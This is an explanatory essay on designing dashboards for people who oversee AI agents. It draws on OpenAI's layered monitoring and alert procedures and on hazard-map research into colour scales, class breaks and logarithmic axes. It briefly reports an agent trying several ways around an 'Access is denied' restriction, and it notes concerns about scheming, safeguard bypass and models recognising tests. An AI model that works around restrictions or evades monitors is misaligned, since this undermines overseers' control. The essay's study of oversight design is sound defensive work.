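# Designing risk displays for people who oversee AI systems

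## What do people who oversee AI systems see, and what does it mean to read it correctly?

A risk display is a screen, chart or map that shows a danger to someone who may have to act on it. Weather services, geological surveys, hospitals and power stations have used such displays for decades. Companies that build artificial intelligence now use them too, because their systems increasingly work as agents. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that carries out long tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software with little human input. An overseer is a person who watches an AI system's behaviour or its test results and can intervene. Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do in a day, so software filters the activity and condenses it into a number, a coloured label or a line on a chart for the overseer.

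People can form different impressions of the same figures depending on the display's colours, scale and layout, and on how it shows uncertainty. Most experimental evidence on these effects comes from hazard maps, which show how likely or how strong a danger is in each place. Few experiments have studied people who oversee AI, although these people now make consequential decisions, sometimes within minutes.

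### From an agent's action to a person's screen

In March 2026, OpenAI explained how it uses a monitor to watch the coding agents its employees use. A monitor is an automated system, often itself an AI model, that reviews another AI's activity and reports signs of trouble. The security journalist Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that OpenAI's monitor ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. The monitor had access to the whole record of a session: the messages, the agent's written reasoning, the commands it issued and their results. It looked for behaviour that did not fit the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session's end, it assigned the session a category and a severity level, and it alerted staff to suspicious sessions.

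By the autumn the chain had grown longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, lists four automated layers followed by a human response. The automated layers are activation probes (layer 0), a model-based reviewer (layer 1), an investigative agent (layer 2) and an automated investigation (layer 3).

A case from March helps show what this means for the person at the end. An agent hit an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways around the restriction, and eventually switched to an approach that complied with it. Suppose an agent did the same under the October arrangement.

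Activation probes would come first. These are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes on the way to its next word. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses*, an account of rules from August 2026, describes classifiers that inspect this activity at every token (a word or a fragment of one). A long session runs to many thousands of tokens, too many for a person to make use of a reading for each. At this stage, anomalies go to other software rather than to a person.

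The model-based reviewer presumably does much the same job as the March monitor, which read a session as text and assigned it a category and a grade. The investigators come next. SecurityWeek says they examine the agent's reasoning and tool use for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour or attempts to bypass safeguards. So in the access-denied case, several programs would have assessed what happened before any person heard of it. The human responder starts from that assessment and works back to the evidence.

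A high-priority alert pages security and research staff directly. Under the August rules they have 30 minutes to prove conclusively that the alert is a false alarm, and if they cannot, they must pause the activity. (This is a different half-hour from the one in March, which measured how quickly the monitor finished its review after a session had ended. The August limit applies to people, while the work may still be running.)

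Sometimes the overseer is the employee who started the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work alone for hours or days, and a monitor the company built to follow each session in full. The monitor can automatically pause the session and alert the user, who can then review the agent's actions and the monitor's interventions, and let the work continue if the monitor misfired. After an alert, then, the user decides whether to restart an agent that has already stopped, whereas the responder with the pager may find the agent still running and has to stop it unless there is proof that nothing is wrong.

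Neither Tarre nor SecurityWeek specifies the order of items on the screen, the colours of the severity levels, or whether a responder sees the monitor's degree of confidence. Those choices could matter a lot to someone with half an hour to decide.

Tarre's March figures cover five months, during which the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, or six or seven a day across the company. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, that is at most one session in 20,000. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misbehaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model would pursue a hidden plan of its own. The monitor examined more than 99.9% of activity. It flagged every case that employees had separately reported through internal channels, as well as some they had not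 reported.

Even this short list of numbers is easy to misread. A manager who saw "1,000 moderate alerts" on a summary screen might well think there had been 1,000 incidents. Many of the alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the defences, and how many of the rest were real problems depends partly on how rare such problems are. The figures also cover only one monitor on one kind of work during one period. In August OpenAI made its newer monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at or above a capability tier it calls Sol. The company estimated that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models. The number of alerts that reach people has probably changed too.

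### Scores, alerts and test results

A screen for overseers can carry three kinds of content. The most basic is the risk score, a number that a monitor gives to a piece of activity. It often runs from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, which makes it look like a probability, but it is one only if somebody has calibrated it by comparing past scores with what investigation later found and adjusting the scores until the two agree. With a calibrated score, about 30% of the sessions that score 0.3 turn out to contain a real problem. Without calibration, the score may still rank sessions sensibly from more to less suspicious, but a session at 0.8 is not necessarily twice as likely to be bad as one at 0.4. Tarre describes OpenAI's teams as receiving a category and a severity level, and does not mention a raw score.

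An alert is a notice sent to a person when a monitor flags some activity for review. It usually depends on a threshold, a value above which the display or the procedure treats a case differently, so a small difference in score can determine whether a session pages someone at night or is never looked at. Alerts commonly carry a severity level, one of a few ordered grades. The grades give only an order, so a reader can tell that "highest" is worse than "moderate" but not by how much. A severity level also doesn't show how confident the monitor is. OpenAI's highest level is for a kind of misbehaviour, and a monitor could in principle assign it on weak evidence.

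Evaluation results, the third kind, report how a model or safeguard did on a test. They describe it in general, whereas an alert concerns one session. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats fixed evaluations as one source of evidence, alongside monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, which deliberately puts a model under stress. It raises two concerns about fixed evaluations, that their results may not hold outside the test (external validity) and that a model may recognise it is being tested.

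Two results from OpenAI show how much caveats can affect what a test result means. In March, OpenAI said that its latest monitor had performed perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage changes to code. It added that the test is easier for the monitor than real deployment in several respects, and that it could not yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses things in ordinary traffic. A dashboard showing "100%" would report the test result accurately but would be a poor guide to the monitor's miss rate in ordinary traffic. In July, OpenAI reported on a test it had run before restoring staff access to its long-running model. It had replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. That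 is encouraging, but the set was small, and a replayed model does not always repeat what it did before, so a second run could have come out somewhat differently.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, pairs alignment tests with close monitoring at the stage where a company's own staff start to use a model. An overseer at that stage may well see a good test result and a new alert about the same model at the same time. The alert may still be correct, because the test result describes how the model behaved on tasks chosen in advance, and the alert may be about something nobody thought to test.

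### Five things a reader has to be able to do

Reading a risk display correctly takes at least five skills, and a person can have some of them without the others. The examples in the table use invented figures.

| Ability | On an AI dashboard | On a hazard map |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a value | The monitor gave this session a risk score of 0.62. | The colour over this village stands for 5 to 10 cm of volcanic ash. |
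| Comparing two values | This session scored higher than the one below it. | Wildfire is more likely in the northern valley than on the coast. |
| Seeing whether a threshold is crossed | The score is above 0.80, so a person has to review the session. | The house lies inside the evacuation zone. |
| Grasping how uncertain the value is | The model failed 3 of 50 tests, so its true failure rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 16%. | The storm could come ashore anywhere along 300 km of coast. |
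| Choosing the action that fits | The responder cannot show that the alert is false in time, and pauses the agent. | The map shows ash but no lava for this town, so the family follows the advice to shelter indoors. |

The fourth row shows a 95% confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data at that level. It is wide because it is based on only 50 tests. If the screen showed only "6%", the overseer could read the value correctly without knowing how uncertain it is.

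The abilities can also lead to different conclusions. Suppose two sessions score 0.79 and 0.82, and the review threshold is 0.80. The scores are nearly the same, but only the second session needs human review. If the monitor's scores also shift by 0.05 when it reviews the same session twice, even the order of the two is in doubt, yet the procedure still applies to the scores on the screen. An overseer who understands only the threshold will see one session as safe and the other as dangerous, while one who understands only the uncertainty may dismiss both.

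Choosing the right action is the hardest of the five to judge from outside, because the correct action depends on the procedure as well as the display. A responder under OpenAI's August rule might think, after 29 minutes, that an alert is probably a false alarm. That may be an excellent reading of the evidence, but the rule requires conclusive proof, so the correct action is still to pause the agent. A screen could help by stating what happens if nobody clears the alert, whereas showing only a low score would encourage the responder to let the agent run.

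So a designer who finds that people can read numbers off a display has tested only the easiest part. People can get a perfect result on the first row of the table and still make the errors further down.

### Why hazard maps are the comparison

A volcanic hazard map and an AI monitoring dashboard both show estimates of things nobody can observe directly. Volcanologists draw hazard zones by studying the deposits of past eruptions and simulating how ash and hot gas would flow down the present slopes. A monitor infers from traces that an agent may be doing something its user did not want. Either estimate could be wrong, but a red area on a map or a score given to two decimals can look like a measurement.

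The dangers are also rare. A common type of earthquake map shows the strength of shaking that has a 2% chance of being exceeded in 50 years, which is about 0.04% a year, or roughly 1 in 2,500. Most people who consult such a map will never feel the shaking it shows. OpenAI's responders saw no real cases at the highest severity level in five months and tens of millions of sessions. People who misread a display of rare dangers may never find out, or may find out only once, whereas someone who misreads a bus timetable finds out the same day. The design therefore has to do more to prevent misreading.

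People who read hazard maps and people who read AI dashboards both have to make decisions based on what they see. A town council decides where to build, a family decides whether to leave, and a responder decides whether to stop an agent. Researchers who study hazard maps can therefore ask what people would do with the information as well as whether they can repeat it. A safety team needs to know both about the people who read its dashboard.

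Hazard maps also differ from AI dashboards. A map ties each danger to a place that its readers often know and may live in, while a dashboard reports on sessions, models and tests. Map readers are largely lay people, while overseers of AI are mostly trained staff. A resident may look at the map once, perhaps on the day of a warning, but a responder returns to the same screen every shift. Experiments are needed to find out whether findings about map readers hold for AI overseers.

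## How does colour change the risk that people read?

A designer can vary a colour's hue, lightness and transparency separately. Hue is what people usually mean by a colour's name, such as red, yellow or blue. Lightness is how close the colour is to white or black, so pink and maroon are both roughly red in hue but far apart in lightness. Transparency is how much of the background shows through. A half-transparent red looks pink over a white page and maroon over a black one, so changing the transparency also changes the lightness people see.

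Designers combine these properties into colour schemes. A sequential scheme runs from light to dark as values rise, for example from pale yellow to dark red. A diverging scheme joins two colour ranges at a midpoint, such as blue to yellow to red. It suits data with a meaningful middle, like temperatures above and below freezing, because readers can quickly see which side a value falls on. A probability starts at zero and only goes up, so the middle of its scale may have no particular meaning, though readers can still find one there.

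### The dark-is-more bias

People tend to read darker colours as larger quantities, even when the legend assigns them to smaller ones. Psychologists call this the dark-is-more bias and usually measure it by timing people's answers. In *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020) showed students maps of animal sightings on an invented planet and asked which half of each map had more. The legend assigned dark colours to "greater" on half the trials and light colours on the other half. The students answered faster when dark meant more. A hotspot, the bull's-eye pattern familiar from weather maps, overrode the bias only when it stood out strongly and reliably marked the larger values.

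Readers of a colour scale also have to decide what there is more of. Soto, Schoenlein and Schloss (2023), in *More of what?*, separated the size of a number from the amount of the thing it measures. Some participants judged how fast an animal had reacted, so 1 second meant more speed than 9 seconds. They tended to associate darker colours with faster reactions, even though faster reactions had smaller numbers. This tendency weakened when the legend showed only numbers, without the words "faster" and "slower".

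The background affects how people read a colour scale that seems to vary in opacity. They expect the areas that look more opaque to represent larger amounts, which researchers call the opaque-is-more bias. On a white background, the darker areas look more opaque, so this bias agrees with the dark-is-more bias. On a black background, the lighter areas look more opaque, and the conflict can cancel or even reverse the dark-is-more bias, according to *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication* (2022). When a scale does not seem to vary in opacity, people read darker as more on either background.

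Most of these experiments measured a delay in reaching the right answer. A delay of a fraction of a second would matter little to someone deciding whether to leave home, so it remained unclear whether the bias could change a decision made without time pressure and with money at stake.

### Leaving a house near a wildfire

Matzen, Howell and colleagues (2024) found in *Transparent Risks* that people were less willing to flee a simulated wildfire when the map showed risk through degrees of transparency. Changing the overlay from blue to a fiery orange made almost no difference. Borders around the risk bands raised the evacuation rate somewhat, but not significantly. In *Transparent Risks Revisited*, Matzen (2025) then tested whether paleness itself made the danger look smaller.

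On each trial, participants saw a map with coloured bands for the chance that the fire would burn each area, and an X for their house. They chose to stay or evacuate, with no time limit, and then learned whether the house had burned. A correct decision earned 5 cents. Evacuating cost 2 cents, and staying in a house that burned cost 10. If the chance of burning is *p*, evacuating earns 5*p* − 2 cents on average and staying earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*. The two are equal at *p* = 0.35, which fits Matzen's statement that the best strategy was to evacuate at 40% or more. Participants did not learn this strategy, but they always had a legend with the correct probability for every colour, so anyone who relied on it had no reason to decide differently when the colours changed.

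In the first experiment, Matzen analysed data from 96 people, who each saw an orange scale with low risk shown as light in one half of the trials and dark in the other. Between the halves, a notice announced the switch and reminded them to check the legend. On maps without borders, they evacuated on 57% of trials when the low-risk bands were light and 63% when those bands were dark. When Matzen drew borders around the bands, the figures were 60% and 61%, which is no real difference. The gap on maps without borders may therefore have arisen only because people struggled to tell the pale bands apart.

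For the second experiment, Matzen shuffled the colours so that light and dark bands alternated, which made the boundaries easy to see. Two groups of thirty people each saw a different arrangement. On maps with six bands, people were significantly more likely to evacuate from a band when it was dark than when it was light, except for the 55–70% band. On maps with nine bands, the difference was significant for five of them. Some people evacuated more readily from a dark band than from a lighter one with a higher probability in the legend. The overall evacuation rates for the two arrangements were 61% and 62%, so comparing only the averages would not have revealed the effect.

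The third experiment put the striped bands on a dark background and tested another 60 people. The effect was smaller but still present, and the only individual bands where it was significant were 40–55% on the six-band maps and 40–50% on the nine-band maps. These are just above the break-even point, where the choice is hardest. Light bands prompted more evacuations on the dark background than on the light one, while dark bands prompted about as many on either. The reason is unclear, because the dark background both sharpened the contrast of the light bands and made the whole translucent overlay look darker.

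In the second experiment, dark colours also led people to leave houses in the 20–30% band, where staying was the better bet, so darker maps are not always safer. The participants were American workers on an online task marketplace, using their own screens, with a few cents at stake. The scale also shifted from yellow to brown as it darkened, so hue may have contributed. Still, the results with shuffled colours are strong evidence that people judged a band partly by its darkness even when the right number was available to them.

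The evidence on transparency is less consistent. Cheong, Bleisch and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the impact of visualization of wildfire hazard upon decision-making under uncertainty*, also paid people according to their decisions, and found that the choice of representation mattered little when people had time to think. Matzen and colleagues acknowledge that evacuation rates in the 2016 study were, if anything, higher for transparent maps than for maps in different hues. The 2016 maps used transparent grey where the 2024 maps used blue or orange, but nobody has shown that this explains the disagreement.

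### When the reader is busy

Overseers usually have more than one thing to look at. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) gave people the animal-sightings task and asked some of them to watch a stream of phone messages at the same time and press a key whenever one mentioned a pet. The first experiment had no time limit, and its analysis included 167 people. The direction of the colour scale had no significant effect on errors among people who did only the map task, but for those who also watched messages, the odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high when dark meant more.

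In a second experiment, with 117 people, each map disappeared after 1.75 seconds. People who were also watching messages missed the fewest deadlines when dark meant more and the legend had "greater" at the top, and they missed more when either convention was broken. Of the studies here, this comes closest to testing someone on a monitoring shift, although the participants were online volunteers reading about imaginary animals. A colour scale that seems harmless when a designer tests it without distractions may cause errors once messages start to arrive.

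### What red and blue mean on a volcano map

People attach meanings to particular hues. For *The influence of probabilistic volcanic hazard map properties on hazard communication*, Thompson, Lindsay and Gaillard (2015) interviewed 14 people in New Zealand, including four volcano scientists and ten specialists in other fields, such as emergency planning and public health. They then surveyed 110 scientists, officials and other professionals. The study's maps showed the chance that an eruption of Tarawera, an active volcano, would drop a given thickness of ash on each place. The researchers drew the same ashfall data in different colour schemes.

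People read a red-to-yellow map as a gradient, with high hazard near the volcano and less further out, but still some in the pale yellow areas. On a blue-yellow-red map, they saw hazard in the red areas and none in the blue. One interviewee said of the low-probability area that "blue would be safe", although the same area had seemed to need some thought when it was yellow. A survey respondent warned that government planners would probably ignore any area in a cold colour. The change in hue had become a threshold for action, whether or not the mapmaker had intended one. Some people also thought the blue meant water, and one official who worked with flood models said the map looked like a flood map.

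The safest areas evidently did not look serious, even though the blue end of such a scale can be quite dark and the dark-is-more bias on its own would make them look that way. *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023) describes a similar exception, in which a strong link between a colour and a subject, such as light yellow and sunshine, overrides the bias. Matzen's orange bands were all from one family of hues, so the most obvious difference between them was darkness. A designer therefore has to check both the lightness of a colour and what its hue suggests.

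About two-thirds of the survey respondents agreed that the colour scheme influenced how much hazard they perceived. The most popular schemes were red-yellow and blue-yellow-red. Among people who chose one of those two, 59% of the scientists preferred red-yellow and 64% of the others preferred blue-yellow-red. Blue-yellow-red made zones easier to pick out, and most officials liked it, but it could make a low hazard look like none. A team that picks colours by asking its users to vote could therefore choose a scheme that understates low risks.

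Thompson and colleagues also compared ways of showing the same values. One map used smooth shading, another used classes (ranges of values drawn in a single colour), and a third added labelled contour lines to the shading. The true chance of ash in the town of Whakatane was about 40–45%. People read it most accurately from the map with contour lines and least accurately from the one with only smooth shading. They found the classes easy to use, but some worried that a boundary would suggest a large jump in danger between neighbouring places. On every version, more than half called the hazard "medium", even though the percentages they read differed.

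For the legend, 51.5% of respondents preferred a percentage together with a frequency ("25% probability (1 in 4 likelihood)"), 37.9% preferred the percentage alone, and 3.9% preferred the frequency alone. Nearly 15% thought "1 in 4" made the hazard seem greater than "25%" did. The researchers recommend giving both, partly because people may treat a very small percentage as zero. But this part of the survey recorded preferences and did not test understanding.

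Most respondents (88%) had a degree, and they were recruited largely through professional networks. They described how they read the colours but did not have to act on a map. Red may also have other meanings elsewhere. The researchers point out that it is a colour of life in Māori culture and of joy in some Eastern cultures.

### The case against rainbow scales

A rainbow scale typically runs from blue through green and yellow to red. Its colours are easy to name but have no obvious order, so a reader cannot tell without the legend whether green means a higher value than yellow. The scale is also light in the middle and dark at both ends, so someone who judges by darkness could mistake the lowest values for high ones.

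A rainbow scale also changes colour quickly in some stretches and slowly in others, so a smooth rise in the data can look like a sharp edge, while a real difference within the green stretch may be hard to see. A black-and-white portrait recoloured with a rainbow scale gains false edges and odd shading, but the face stays recognisable with a scale whose lightness changes evenly. Physicians looking for disease in images of arteries have also made more errors with rainbow colours.

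However, Cheong and colleagues found that people under time pressure decided best with spectral hues and did worse with more carefully designed maps. A likely reason is that the task required people to identify one band, and green is quicker to find in a legend than the third-lightest of nine oranges. Distinct hues may help people look up a single value but still distort the overall pattern. That would make them reasonable for a few named categories and poor for a continuous score.

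### Readers who cannot tell the colours apart

Colour vision deficiency, or colour blindness, affects about 1 in 12 men and 1 in 200 women, according to Wakeling and MacLeod's *Colour and communication in geoscience*. It occurs when some of the eye's colour-sensitive cells are missing or do not work normally, and the common forms make red and green hard to distinguish. In a team of twelve men, the chance that at least one has it is about 65%. The condition can go completely unnoticed at work.

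Software can show designers roughly what a colour-blind reader would see. Eos, an earth-science magazine, showed one storm in the US National Weather Service's radar colours and in a replacement scale, simulating how each would look with ordinary vision and with two kinds of red-green deficiency. The replacement is also a spectral scale, so designers can use several hues without excluding colour-blind readers. After their interviewees raised the problem, Thompson and colleagues switched to colours from ColorBrewer, a free tool for choosing map palettes, and ran a similar check by viewing the old and new maps through a filter. The three highest classes, where confusion would be most dangerous, were easier to tell apart on the new map.

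Designers need to ask colour-blind people whether they understand the map, because a filter cannot show this. *Colours and maps for communicating natural hazards to users* (Engeset, Pfuhl and colleagues, 2022) reports two surveys of people with and without colour vision deficiency about warnings for avalanches, floods and other dangers. The first survey, of 79 people, compared traffic-light palettes, legends and patterns from Varsom, Norway's hazard-warning website. The second, of 960 people from several countries, tested four palettes and six versions of a map that grades terrain by its exposure to avalanches.

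The researchers concluded that Varsom should improve its colours, legends and maps. The traffic-light palette of Meteoalarm, a European weather-warning service, communicated danger levels best, but they advised adding symbols for colour-blind users. The colours that European resorts use to grade ski runs worked for both groups on the avalanche terrain maps.

### Colour on an AI safety screen

None of these experiments asked anyone to read a monitor's scores or decide whether to stop an agent, so every recommendation for AI screens involves an untested step.

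These findings probably apply most directly to heat maps, grids in which colour shows a value. Suppose each row is an agent, each column is an hour, and each cell's colour shows the highest risk score in that hour. On a light page, the grid should use a sequential scheme with dark cells for high scores, and the legend should have the highest score at the top. If one panel shows risk and the next shows a "safety score" on which 95 is good, dark cells will suggest more danger in one and more safety in the other. It would be better to convert the safety score to a risk score. Responders may eventually learn an unusual scale, but these studies were too short to show this.

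A diverging colour scheme can mark a review threshold with its midpoint, but the volcano survey suggests that people might then read a blue cell just below the threshold as free of risk.

Software for reading an agent's transcript might lay a translucent tint over each suspicious passage, with a more solid tint for a higher score. If overseers respond to tinted text as people responded to the wildfire maps, they will be too relaxed about middling scores, which would look faint. Adding outlines may help only a little. Printing the score beside the passage seems more promising, because people who were told the fire risk in a plain sentence evacuated on 65–67% of trials in all three of Matzen's 2025 experiments, at least as often as those who saw any of the maps. But those experiments did not combine a tint with a number shown in the same place, so a team would have to test that combination.

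Dark mode can change which colours look high. *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* explains that a scale looks more like varying opacity the more closely it blends into the background colour. On a black screen, a scale that fades to black at its low end would make bright cells look solid and therefore high, while a scale that does not fade would leave dark cells looking high. If software inverts the page but keeps the old colours, two colleagues with different settings might therefore read the same grid differently. The cautious choice is to keep the heat map on a light panel in both modes. A separate dark-mode scale, with bright and solid colours for high scores, might work just as well, but it would need its own test.

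Red and green status marks have the clearest defect, since some staff will not be able to tell them apart. Each mark also needs a shape and a word, such as a triangle with "review". Overseers could also read a green tick as a finding that the session was safe, just as blue looked like an absence of ash. A score below the threshold means only that the monitor did not flag the session for review. A screen could show those sessions in grey and use colour only for the ones that need attention, as some control rooms do with alarms. It is unclear whether overseers would then look more carefully at the grey sessions or ignore them.

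## How do scales and class boundaries change what people read?

Suppose a monitor gives three sessions risk scores of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.39, and the dashboard changes colour at 0.2 and 0.4. The first two sessions get different colours although their scores differ by only 0.02, while the last two get the same colour although their scores differ by 0.18. An overseer who goes by colour will think the second session is closer in risk to the third than to the first, and a better palette won't correct this.

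Other breaks give other pictures of the same scores.

| Colour changes at | Session at 0.19 | Session at 0.21 | Session at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.4 | lowest colour | middle colour | middle colour |
| 0.3 and 0.6 | lowest colour | lowest colour | middle colour |
| 0.5 only | lower colour | lower colour | lower colour |
| every 0.1 | second colour | third colour | fourth colour |

All four displays are accurate, and a legend would let a careful reader work out the range for each session. Some of the people Thompson and colleagues surveyed about volcano maps worried about such false jumps. Classes are still popular because people struggle to match a shade to a point on a continuous scale. *Criteria-based visualization design for hazard maps* (Schneider, Cotton and Schweizer, 2023) cites an experiment in which people made more errors with continuous elevation maps than with classed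 ones, particularly when judging steepness.

### Ways to choose the breaks

Mapmakers often use a formula to set the breaks between classes. For example, a designer might use three colours to show nine sessions with scores of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.25 and 0.90. Equal intervals divide the scale from 0 to 1 into thirds, which puts eight sessions in the lowest class and none in the middle, so 0.25 looks the same as 0.01. Quantiles put the same number of sessions in each class, so 0.08 gets the same alarming colour as 0.90. The Fisher method, also called natural breaks, minimizes the variation within each class. It groups the first seven sessions together and puts 0.25 and 0.90 in separate classes.

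The Fisher result looks the most sensible, but the method suits a printed map better than a live dashboard. Its breaks depend on the data, so if the software recalculates them every hour, a session can change colour only because other sessions arrived. Quantiles have a worse problem, because they put a third of the sessions in the top colour even on a day when nothing has gone wrong.

Juergens (2020), in *Trustworthy COVID-19 Mapping*, gives four to six classes as a rule of thumb, because too many confuse readers and too few can hide information. Schneider and colleagues found similar advice elsewhere to use five to seven, but they found no experiments on how the number of classes changes the danger people perceive.

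Designers can also hide high values by averaging the data before they divide it into classes. Juergens compares two maps of Germany's COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people on 6 July 2020, one by state and one by county. Local hot spots that are obvious on the county map don't show on the state map. The two maps also use the same colours for different ranges, so a reader who moves from one to the other has to learn the legend again. A dashboard that averages risk scores by team could similarly hide a single very suspicious session.

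### Redrawing Germany's earthquake map

Germany's national earthquake map shows the strength of shaking that has a 10% chance of being exceeded in 50 years. The original version used 16 classes in rainbow colours. The classes were wider at higher values, and the legend continued well past the highest value on the map, probably because a set of related maps shared it.

Schneider and colleagues redesigned it using explicit criteria. The colours had to follow a natural order, change in even steps, be easy to tell apart, have suitable associations and work for colour-blind readers. The classes had to group similar values and separate dissimilar ones, and there had to be enough of them to show the main patterns but not too many. Where possible, the breaks between classes had to fall at meaningful values. The researchers could base the colour criteria on experiments, but their criteria for classes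 rely more on judgement because they found no earlier study of how different ways of choosing classes affect people's perception of a hazard.

They chose 0.4 metres per second squared as the meaningful value, the level of shaking above which Germany requires earthquake-resistant design for ordinary buildings. They put three classes below it, in shades of yellow, and five above it, from orange through red to dark brown. Within each part, they set the other breaks with the Fisher method. They also tried a method designed for data with a few very high values, but it put most of its extra classes in the south-west and made the hazard look concentrated there. They rejected quantiles because these blurred the difference between high and very high hazard.

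In a test of both maps, 38 early-career researchers in science and engineering used one and then the other, in random order. They read cities' values about equally well, with 71.9% correct on the old map and 77.2% on the new one. About 85% of the errors on each map were off by a single class. When a city spanned several colours, participants often gave a lower value, although the question asked for the highest.

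The new map conveyed how the hazard spreads much better than the old one. With the new map, 81.6% agreed that a city near a high-hazard zone could expect damaging shaking, compared with 36.8% with the old one. The share who recognized that damage is possible even where the mapped hazard is low rose from 60.5% to 89.5%. The maps did not differ significantly in conveying that the very highest hazard stands apart or that the spatial pattern matters more than exact values.

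The researchers also asked which cities needed earthquake-resistant buildings, without marking the threshold on either map. For two cities at opposite ends of the scale, 78.9% of answers matched the building code with the old map and 81.6% with the new one. For the harder cases of Freiburg, which is above the threshold, and Frankfurt, which is below it, 34.2% matched with the old map and 65.8% with the new one. This large difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Even if the improvement is real, about a third of answers with the new map were still wrong, which suggests that a change from yellow to orange is a poor substitute for a label that states the threshold.

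Mohadjer, Ergün and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Expert Understanding of Hazard Maps*, tested the two designs on 20 members of the public at a science festival in Tübingen and tracked their eye movements. Eight of the nine people who used the new map read a city's hazard level correctly, compared with three of the nine who used the rainbow map. People with the new map also tended to look more at the high-hazard zones. The differences in answers were generally not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in where people looked. An exact test on the counts of eight and three gives a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, which is weak evidence because this question had the most striking result of several.

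Neither study can show whether better classes improved anything, because the colours changed at the same time. In the old version, places with moderate hazard were blue or green, which people may have found reassuring wherever the class breaks fell. Separating the two effects would require testing four maps, one for each combination of colours and classes.

### Linear and logarithmic axes

On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 20 to 30. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a logarithmic axis to chart the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, and some risk matrices have rows that go up in powers of ten.

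The table shows where three probabilities would sit on a chart 10 cm tall.

| Probability | Height on a linear axis from 0 to 0.1 | Height on a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 cm | 3.3 cm |
| 0.01 | 1 cm | 6.7 cm |
| 0.1 | 10 cm | 10 cm |

Suppose these are the chances that three kinds of session contain a real problem, and that agents run 10,000 sessions of each kind a day. Those sessions would produce about 10, 100 and 1,000 problems a day. The linear axis fairly represents the harm and the workload, because about 90% of the problems come from the third kind. However, if an update made the safest kind ten times as dangerous, its point would rise by only 9 mm on the linear axis. It would rise by more than 3 cm on the logarithmic axis, where the change would be hard to miss.

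A logarithmic axis never reaches zero, so the designer has to choose where it starts. Starting this one at 0.001 would move the lowest point from 3.3 cm to the bottom of the axis. Because bar length depends on this choice, it means very little on a logarithmic axis. The axis is also a poor choice for uncalibrated risk scores, because it shows equal ratios as equal distances, and the ratios between such scores mean little.

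### What people made of COVID-19 charts

In the spring of 2020, newspapers and governments published both linear and logarithmic charts of the same COVID-19 deaths, and several groups of researchers tested how people read them. For *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents a curve of total deaths on one of the two scales and asked in which of two weeks deaths had increased more. According to the researchers' own summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% answered correctly with the linear chart and 41% with the logarithmic one, which is worse than guessing. Both groups were about equally confident. The logarithmic curve was flattening while weekly deaths were still rising, which probably led many people to the wrong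 answer.

It is less clear whether the axis changed what people wanted done. Romano and colleagues report effects on worry and on support for several policies, but the differences between the two groups were significant only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including how well people had understood the chart. The chart itself had affected that understanding, so the adjustment could have created differences as well as revealed them. In *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians and found essentially no effect on support for confinement or on when people expected to return to work. More than half gave confinement the maximum score, though, which left little room for a chart to raise support. In *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, Ryan and Evers (2020)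 did find that logarithmic charts made the disease seem less dangerous and reduced support for action.

The studies also disagree about predictions. Romano's participants overestimated the next week's deaths with both charts, and by more with the logarithmic one. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers usually guessed too low. They did worst with a linear axis that went up to 10,000 when the data had not yet reached 1,000, which squashed the early growth along the bottom of the chart. With a logarithmic scale, the axis's range made no difference to their predictions.

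Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Hutzler's volunteers first had a short briefing on logarithmic scales. They were also predicting rapid growth, whereas the real epidemic in Romano's chart was already slowing. A reader of the summary pointed out that Romano's logarithmic chart also had no labels between 10,000 and 100,000.

*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) tested both kinds of task on 95 students in Vilnius, using invented case numbers for three countries. On three questions about what the chart showed, 86%, 95% and 93% were right with the linear axis, against 42%, 42% and 54% with the logarithmic one. A common mistake on the logarithmic axis was to read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it is about 300. But when the students had to say which of two countries' paths a third would follow, 96% were right with the logarithmic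 axis and 60% with the linear one. So a linear axis is better for an overseer who needs to know how many alerts came in today, but a logarithmic one may well be better for an overseer who wants to know early whether a problem is doubling every week.

Half of these students were studying computer science, and at first they did no better than the language students. A short lesson reduced the errors on both axes, and the students with more mathematics learned more from it. A safety team therefore shouldn't assume that technical staff can read a logarithmic chart without help, but a few minutes of training may be worthwhile.

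### One person's risk on a scale

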